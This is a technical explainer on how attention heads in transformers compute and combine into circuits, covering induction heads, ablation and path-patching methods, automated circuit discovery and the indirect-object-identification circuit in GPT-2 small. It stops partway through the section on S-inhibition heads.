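# Attention heads as circuit components: how model behaviour is divided among groups of heads

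## What an attention head computes and how heads combine

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current language model. It moves information from one place in a text to another. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several heads. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Heads matter to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, because some of them seem to do jobs that can be described in a short sentence, such as finding the previous word or copying a name that appeared earlier. If enough heads have jobs like that, researchers could explain a complicated behaviour as the combined work of a few groups of heads. Much research since 2021 has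 tried to find out to what extent this is true.

### From tokens to logits

A model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. The residual stream at each position is a running total that starts with the vector for the token there. In GPT-2 small, it is 768 numbers long. Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, the attention heads add information from other positions. Then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the updated stream at each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

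The residual stream after the last layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever an early head writes stays there unless a later component writes the negative of it. A head in layer 1 can therefore pass a result straight to a head in layer 9. Each head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and heads whose subspaces do not overlap hardly affect one another.

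### The formula for one head

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. Training fixes four weight matrices for the head, and three of them turn each position's stream into a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

The head compares the query at the position where it is reading with the key at every position it can read. Softmax turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, and the weights are the attention pattern:

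A_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d_head )

Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division keeps scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Finally the head averages the values by those weights and passes the result through the fourth matrix:

output_i = W_O ( Σ_j A_ij v_j )

In models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, j runs over position i and the positions before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the canonical form and lists variants that newer models use. In Llama 3, for instance, several heads share one set of keys and values.

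Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output depends on W_V and W_O only through the product W_OV = W_O W_V. They named these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a position, using only the residual stream at that position.

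This division of labour produces odd mistakes in very small models. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit directs attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in one-layer models.

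The QK half is much easier to inspect than the OV half, since anyone can plot an attention pattern. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the OV half as opaque because nothing makes the individual numbers in a value vector correspond to anything a person could name.

### One head by hand

This example uses invented numbers and the text "Anna said that", with one token per word. A head reads at "that", where the model has to predict the next token. The head's query there is (2, 0, 1, 0). The query has four numbers, so the head divides each score by √4 = 2.

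| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | OV circuit writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| said | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| that | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

The weights come from e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which total 11.11; 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.665, and likewise for the others. The last column gives what the OV circuit makes of each token's stream, with all coordinates after the second at zero to keep the sum short. The head's output is

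0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (0, 0) = (1.995, 0.245)

and the head adds that vector to the stream at "that".

Now suppose the unembedding computes the logit for "Anna" as the first coordinate minus the second, and the logit for "Ben" as the second coordinate alone. The head adds 1.75 to the "Anna" logit and 0.245 to the "Ben" logit, which shifts the difference between them by about 1.5 in favour of "Anna".

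If we flip one sign, so that the OV circuit writes (−3, 0) for "Anna", the attention pattern stays the same, with 0.665 still on "Anna", but the head now lowers Anna's logit by 2.24. We therefore can't distinguish the two heads by their attention patterns alone.

### Why each head has a measurable share of a logit

Textbook descriptions of the transformer stack the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same computation as the one above, because cutting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a share from every head and every MLP. A head's share, called its direct contribution to that logit, is the head's output multiplied by the unembedding,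 as in the example.

In real models, before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by an amount that depends on everything in the stream at that position. For a fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this multiplies all contributions by nearly the same factor, so comparisons between heads on that input remain sound. Removing a head, however, slightly changes the factor for all the others.

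A more serious limit is that the direct contribution leaves out what later heads and MLPs do with a head's output. A head can have almost no direct effect on any logit and still be essential because a later head depends on its output.

### Heads that read other heads

A later head can take in an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues named the three cases accordingly. In query composition (Q-composition), the earlier output changes the query, and so changes what the later head matches on. In key composition (K-composition), it changes the key at a position that the later head might read, and so changes whether that position matches. In value composition (V-composition), the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, without any change to the later head's attention pattern. The pair then behaves like one additional head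 whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such "virtual" heads could do something like attend to the subject of the previous clause.

The best-understood case is K-composition in induction, where a model completes a repeated pattern. Suppose the surname "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", has appeared once in a text, and the text has just reached "Durs" again.

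1. Back at the first "ley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position to the left and writes into the stream at "ley" that the token before it was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. It builds its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first "ley" amounts to "preceded by Durs", and it matches.
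3. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "ley".

One layer could not do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "ley" and the second "Durs" share no information until the first layer adds it. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. The previous-token head is easy to misjudge when viewed alone, because it only attends to the token one step back.

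In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise the logit of the token it attends to. They argued that such heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones better. Their evidence covered 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations (removals of a head's output). It was causal for small models without MLPs but mostly correlational for large ones.

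*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences when the outputs of their induction heads were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of other heads in these models had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its ability without its induction heads but stayed above chance. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another kind of induction head, which copies whole words and phrases by meaning. When they removed the token-level induction heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

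Researchers can also look for composition in the weights, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues' score for K-composition is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )

with W_QK from the later head, W_OV from the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in the directions from which the later head makes its keys. Putting the transpose of W_QK in its place gives the score for Q-composition, and putting the later head's own W_OV there gives the score for V-composition. Their first plot, for a two-layer model, showed one significant link, from a previous-token head to the induction heads. It came from faulty code. The corrected plot still has that link, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

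Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed these scores for every eligible pair of heads in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) has the highest K-composition score into each of the five induction heads. Wang found this from the weights, without choosing a behaviour beforehand. V-composition looks rare, with 65% of the head pairs scoring clearly below chance and 25% clearly above. The scores show which connections the weights permit, but a permitted connection may go unused on real text. Wang therefore froze the outputs of thirty heads that the scores had picked out, including all five induction heads. GPT-2 small lost 94.7% of the advantage it normally gains when a random sequence repeats. The median loss from freezing random groups of the same size was 1.9%,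 and the loss from freezing only the five induction heads was 60.8%. The two-head account above is evidently a minimum, and a trained model uses more heads for induction than those that pass the test.

Q-composition also has a clear example in language models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) traces these models' induction heads to a head in layer 0 that records each position's neighbour. That head's output helps build both the query at the masked position and the key at the position that holds the answer, so Q-composition and K-composition operate together.

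### What counts as a circuit

The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit. Picture the whole model as a graph, with a node for every component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph of it: some of the nodes and some of the edges, which researchers claim are responsible for one behaviour. For induction the smallest version runs from the token embeddings to the previous-token head, from there into the keys of the induction head, and on to the logits, with further edges that supply the induction head's query and value directly from the embeddings. The circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" has some two dozen heads. (The QK and OV circuits share the word, confusingly, but they are parts of a single head.)

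Under this definition, the nodes don't have to be heads. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes circuits made of components from circuits made of features, which are directions in the model's activity that represent concepts. Heads are convenient nodes because the architecture already defines them, but a model may not divide its work by head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found functional parts in the attention layers of a small four-layer model that typically span several heads.

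### Why researchers began with heads

Researchers studied single heads before this mathematics was developed. In 2019 Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. For each word, they took the other word a head attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a baseline that always picked the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. No single head did well across all grammatical relations; the best reached 34.5%.

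They also found that in BERT's middle layers over half of all attention went to a separator token, and that changing this attention barely affected the output. They proposed that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply, which makes the separator an early example of an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues later plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vectors, because a head attends strongly to such a position but moves almost no information from it.

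The first large pruning experiments were published the same year. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and found heads that attend to an adjacent token, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and one first-layer head that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. In an English–Russian model, they pruned 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), and BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, fell by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable positional and grammatical roles were pruned last.

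Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models. When they removed heads one at a time from a translation encoder with 96 of them, only eight of the removals made a statistically significant difference, and in four of those cases the translations improved. When they removed many heads together, from anywhere in the model, performance held up until about 20% were gone from the translation model and 40% from BERT, then fell sharply. Voita and colleagues had been able to remove far more, probably because they kept training the encoder as they pruned, so the remaining heads could adjust. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests one possible reason for the surplus. In its simplified mathematical model of attention, pruning did little harm as long as roughly one head remained for each hidden feature in the data.

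These experiments changed what researchers accepted as evidence about a head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the shift from plotting attention to removing heads. Critics had already shown in 2019 that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction, so a pattern that made sense to a person did not show that the model relied on it.

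## How a head is given a role

A role is a claim about where a head attends, what it writes, and which later component uses the result. Researchers test these parts separately, usually starting with the test that takes the least work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave many of the tests their present form. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which is the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit difference, here the logit of the right answer, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind.

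### Reading the attention pattern

Researchers start by plotting where each head attends on prompts for the task. At the last token of an IOI prompt, three heads in layers 9 and 10 put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. This suggests that they copy the name, but prompts built from one template can mislead. A head that attends to "Mary" might be selecting names in general, the first name in the sentence, or whatever follows "When".

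Random tokens remove these alternatives. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and computed three averages for every head:

- the previous-token score, which is the attention from each token to the one before it;
- the duplicate-token score, which is the attention from a token in the second half to the same token in the first half;
- the induction score, which is the attention from a token in the second half to the token that followed it in the first half.

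On random tokens, L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, L3H0 and L0H1 were among the top three for duplicates, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five for induction. All six had shown the same patterns on IOI prompts. L0H10 attends from the second "John" back to the first on IOI prompts, but it did not stand out on random tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that on ordinary text this head attends mostly to the current token, and attends to earlier tokens only when the current one is a repeated name. A high score on random tokens is therefore good evidence that a head has a role, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

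*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) screens heads by applying fixed thresholds to this kind of reading. A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention to the target positions divided by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a head that gives 0.2 of its attention to the single target has a selectivity of 51, just above the 50 that Xu requires of an induction head. This threshold is partly a convention. In Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, three heads pass at 50 and account for 94% of the damage that ablation can do to induction, but finding the full set of six requires a threshold of 30. Sorting heads by their strongest pattern would miss many induction heads because of attention sinks; in some models, the first token is the strongest target for more than 70% of heads. Xu therefore checks every head for the pattern of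 interest, whatever else it attends to.

### Testing what the head writes

Two heads with the same attention pattern can push a logit in opposite directions, so a head's output has to be tested separately. Wang and colleagues did this with a copy score calculated from the head's weights. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was. The three heads that attend to the answer all scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, are negative heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. They scored 98% only after Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of their OV matrices, compared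 with 12% for an average head under the same change.

The copy score assumes perfect attention, which a head rarely has on a real prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore also projected each head's actual output onto the unembedding vectors of the two names, which gives the head's direct contribution to each name's logit. For the copying heads, the attention to a name and the contribution to its logit had a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They left out the final layer normalisation, so the contributions are not on the true logit scale, but approximating the normalisation gave similar correlations.

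Both tests suit heads whose output directly affects the logits. They may show no effect for a head whose output only changes where a later head attends.

### Removing the head

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a head, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that vector, and zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the head's supposed role. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

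Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes. For example, every IOI prompt repeats a name, and a head that signals this repetition does so on all of them. Its average over IOI prompts therefore contains the signal, and the ablation changes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. They averaged each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

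Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The replacement is then something the head produces, whereas an average may resemble none of its outputs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred resampling for this reason. However, when they tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with resampled values.

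An ablation also needs a control, because removing any few heads from an important layer may hurt performance. Xu removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and in a further run removes every head in those layers. In one test, Xu used a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Zeroing four heads in layer 0 cut its accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer had no effect. Xu trained this model from six random starting points, and each time it learned the task with different heads. A head's role therefore applies only to one trained model, and a label such as "L0H3" doesn't identify a head with the same role in another model of the same design.

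A large loss under these controls is strong evidence that the model uses the heads. A small loss is harder to interpret, since other heads sometimes make up for the missing ones (self-repair).

### Patching between matched prompts

Resampling becomes more informative when the two prompts differ in only one respect, such as which name is repeated. This is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

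effect(n) = L( run on x_clean, with n set to its value on x_other ) − L( run on x_clean )

Here x_clean is the prompt that produces the behaviour, x_other is the prompt paired with it, and L is the measure of success, such as the logit difference. The model recomputes everything after n as usual. If only the repeated name differs between the prompts, only information that depends on this name can cause the effect.

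The formula describes noising, which puts a value from the other prompt into the clean run. Denoising does the reverse, putting the clean value into the run on the other prompt. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, noising one changes little because the other still works, so both look unimportant. Denoising either one restores the answer, so both look important. The results are reversed if the model needs both heads.

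Researchers can also choose prompts so that the mechanisms they aren't studying cancel out. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some components will favour an animal because its name is a common word. If half the prompts ask which is smaller, the effects of those components cancel in the average. But real errors in an explanation can cancel in the same way, making the explanation look better than it is.

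### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total effect through all paths. To establish the head's role, researchers also need to know which component uses its output, and whether that output enters through the component's queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find this out. It takes a sender (the head under study), a receiver (a later head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream) and two prompts, x_orig and x_new.

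1. Run the model on x_new and save every head's output.
2. Run the model on x_orig and save every head's output.
3. Run it on x_orig again. Give the sender its output from x_new and freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 2. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the value that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the model on x_orig a last time with no frozen heads, and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute.
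5. Subtract the logit difference in step 4 from the normal one. Average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect may still involve some processing by MLPs.

An invented model has three heads, A, B and C, one in each of its three layers, and no MLPs. On x_orig the logit difference is 4.0. A contributes 0.5 of this directly, B contributes 1.0 and C contributes 2.5. B's value depends on A's output, and without A's information B contributes only 0.3. C's query also depends on A, and without A's information C attends to the wrong name more often and contributes only 0.5.

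| What takes its value from x_new | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | – |
| A's output, by every route (activation patching) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| A → logits | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A → value of B | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| A → query of C | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A → key or value of C | 4.0 | 0 |

In the row for C's query, for example, A's output is replaced in step 3 with its output from x_new and B stays frozen, so C forms a query without A's information. In step 4, A and B run normally and contribute 0.5 and 1.0, while C uses the query recorded in step 3 and contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.0.

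A has the smallest direct contribution of the three heads, yet patching it causes a loss of 3.2, with 0.5 direct and 2.7 indirect. Most of the indirect effect goes through C's query, so A's role is mainly to steer C's attention. This role would not have been visible from A's own attention pattern or from a projection onto the logits. The direct and indirect losses sum exactly to the total because this toy model is linear. In a real model, softmax and layer normalisation make the routes interact, so the parts may not sum to the total.

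Researchers usually apply path patching backwards from the logits. They find the heads that affect the logits directly, make those heads' inputs the new receivers, and repeat. When Wang and colleagues took the keys of the induction heads as receivers, two senders stood out, L4H11 and L2H2. These heads also had the highest previous-token scores on random tokens. No sender had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so this is another case of K-composition, found here by intervening on a running model.

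Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from single routes to whole explanations. They listed the paths that matter under an explanation, fed a different text through all the others, and measured how much the model's loss changed. They tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. Of all the paths through its two induction heads, they kept only the current token feeding the query, the copied token feeding the value, and the previous-token head feeding the key. This explained 28.2% of what the induction heads did for the model's predictions. Many first-layer heads partly attend to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Adding those paths raised the figure to 48.6%. The explanation of the keys barely improved, which suggests that the induction heads match on more than the single previous token.

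### The dispute over attention as explanation

In this procedure, researchers use attention patterns to form hypotheses and interventions to decide between them. This distinction goes back to a dispute in 2019, which Kadem and Zheng review. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction, and argued that the observed pattern therefore cannot count as the explanation for it. Serrano and Smith compared attention with gradient-based importance scores and found only a weak correlation. Removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the prediction.

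Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether an explanation is plausible (makes sense to people) is separate from whether it is faithful (describes what the model really does). On this view, the critics had refuted the claim that attention patterns are faithful explanations as they stand, but had not shown that the patterns are useless, since a plausible pattern is still a hypothesis worth testing. According to Kadem and Zheng, Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into tests in 2020. Removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should do substantial damage, and removing the other parts should do little.

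V-composition also supports the critics, because a head that attends to one word may be using information that an earlier head moved there from another word. In GPT-2 small, for example, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend from the end of an IOI prompt to the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on the position of the first "John", though they hardly attend to it.

Interventions settle part of the dispute, because if patching a head lowers the logit difference, the model was using that head's output on those prompts, whatever its attention pattern looked like. They do not settle Jain and Wallace's point about uniqueness, since a head can matter even if other attention patterns would have worked too. Kadem and Zheng add that the tests for faithfulness assume a component matters equally whatever else is present. This assumption fails when two heads do the same job,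 because the harm appears only when both are removed.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Path patching by hand is slow. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between components if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The user supplies prompts, matched corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC starts at the logits and works back towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, gives the edge its value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model. It removes the edge for good if

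D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of it so far, and D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree exactly. A larger τ leaves a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, which covered all five types of component in the known circuit, and other researchers had already found every one of these edges by hand. On the IOI task, ACDC missed the negative heads unless the threshold was very small, because these heads make performance worse and a search for components that improve it tends to discard them. The results also depended heavily on the threshold, the measure of success and the choice of corrupted prompts. ACDC returns only a graph, so a person still has to work out what each head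 does.

The cost is a further problem, because every edge needs its own run of the model. At the level of single neurons it becomes prohibitive. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the rest of the model as linear:

estimate(n) = ( n(x_other) − n(x_clean) ) · ∂L/∂n

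with the gradient ∂L/∂n taken on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimate for every component.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and kept those with the highest scores. Averaged over three tasks, the resulting circuits matched hand-found ones better than ACDC's did. But the scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were on average too large by a factor of about two. A method can evidently find most of the right edges without measuring their effects well. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, because they probably include some unnecessary edges and omit important ones, as Conmy and colleagues warn.

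The approximation fails in several known ways. If L is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, it gives zero for everything, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. It can also underestimate effects when attention is saturated. Suppose a head scores one of two positions 6 points higher than the other, which gives that position a weight of 0.998. If the other prompt removes this advantage, the weight falls by 0.498, to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it.

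They also describe how the estimate can fail when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 3.0 and the indirect effect is −2.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 7%, the estimated total is 0.004, one-fiftieth of the true value. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

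Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and the task. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and the curvature at the patched component itself was almost no help in predicting it. They therefore add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L through the whole downstream network. On the IOI task in Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps cut it to 3.5%. In Pythia 410M, however, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

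Zhang and Wang's example of a head that attribution patching underrates is L4H11 in GPT-2 small. True patching ranks it seventh in importance for the IOI task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, and the correction raises it only to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, which conflicts with its previous-token score on random tokens.) A researcher who kept the top twenty heads by attribution would have missed it. Zhang and Wang suggest screening all heads with a method that takes little compute, then correcting only those where the second-order term is large compared with the estimate. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, using 28% of the compute.

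All these methods start again for each behaviour. So do methods that learn a mask or gate for each component, such as causal head gating. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. A version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts first reduces the graph to 3,000 edges. The policy then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or all the edges out of one component, until it chooses to stop. Its reward at each step is the change in

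w (1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and f is the circuit's faithfulness, from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for one that reproduces the full model's predictions. The target τ lies slightly below what all 3,000 edges together can reach. Because λ is large, cutting edges pays only while faithfulness stays near that target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four versions each of the IOI task, the number comparison and the documentation task) and then applied it unchanged to seven others. Earlier research had identified the components for six of these seven, and the policy's circuits contained most or all of those components, including all 7 for choosing "he" or "she" and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. Brief further training on each new behaviour improved the circuits. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long usually produced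 larger circuits, so some general skill at pruning had carried over.

However, the circuits are not especially small. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. The policy's figures for the last three behaviours are from after the further training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Attribution with averaged gradients | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
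| Number comparison | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| "He" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not within 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (reached 0.72) | not within 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |

ACDC's circuits were smaller than the policy's for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The policy needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, and ACDC needed between 3,400 and 20,000. But training the policy took about 600,000 runs, so on these figures it would use fewer runs in total than ACDC only after roughly a hundred behaviours. The further training takes another 40,000 runs each time, which is more than ACDC needed.

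Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small became possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges, half of the whole graph. Yet the textbook explanation of induction involves just two heads.

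## The head groups that pick the right name in GPT-2 small

In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". As far as its authors knew, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. GPT-2 small has groups of heads that roughly match these three steps. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back, so they found the groups in reverse order.

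### The task and the reference prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. One prompt is "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the school. John gave it to". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each word on these lists is a single token, so the same position holds the same kind of word in all prompts from one template. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the repeated name comes first in half the prompts and second in the rest. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", which later turned out to matter.

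On these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which means the right name was about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name's probability averaged 49%, since the model also gave some probability to words that are not names, such as "the".

The reference prompts for patching and ablation have three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ben gave a drink to", so nothing in the prompt indicates whether the next name should be Alice or Tom.

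### Name movers

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. They patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final token, "to", and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these three heads normally push the output towards the right name. Patching L10H7 or L11H10, which are negative name movers, raised it.

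L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 are the three heads that attend mostly to the right name and copy it, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. If all three are removed, backup name movers do most of the copying instead.

A name mover would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary" if it attended to "John". Its attention pattern must therefore determine which name it copies, and the next step was to find out what controls that pattern.

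### S-inhibition heads

An earlier head could influence a name mover through its values, keys or query. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers appeared to copy them. They also expected little influence through the key at "Mary". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the residual stream at "Mary" cannot contain anything about the second "John", which comes later. The query is computed at "to", after both names and the second "John", so it can depend on all of them.

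Wang and colleagues patched each earlier head's route into the name movers' queries and found that four heads had the largest effects: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these heads normally reduce the name movers' attention to "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

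Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, later also examined the keys. They isolated the part of the residual stream that L9H9 uses to select the positions it attends to, and found that the size of this part cleanly separates names from other words. It seems that the keys mark which tokens are names, and the query determines which name L9H9 attends to.

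The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output at "to" could carry a token signal or a position signal. A token signal would carry the name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would carry the location of the first "John", so that the name movers attend less to that location whatever name is there.

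To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts and patched them into the original run. For the Mary and John sentence, the basic alterations look like this:

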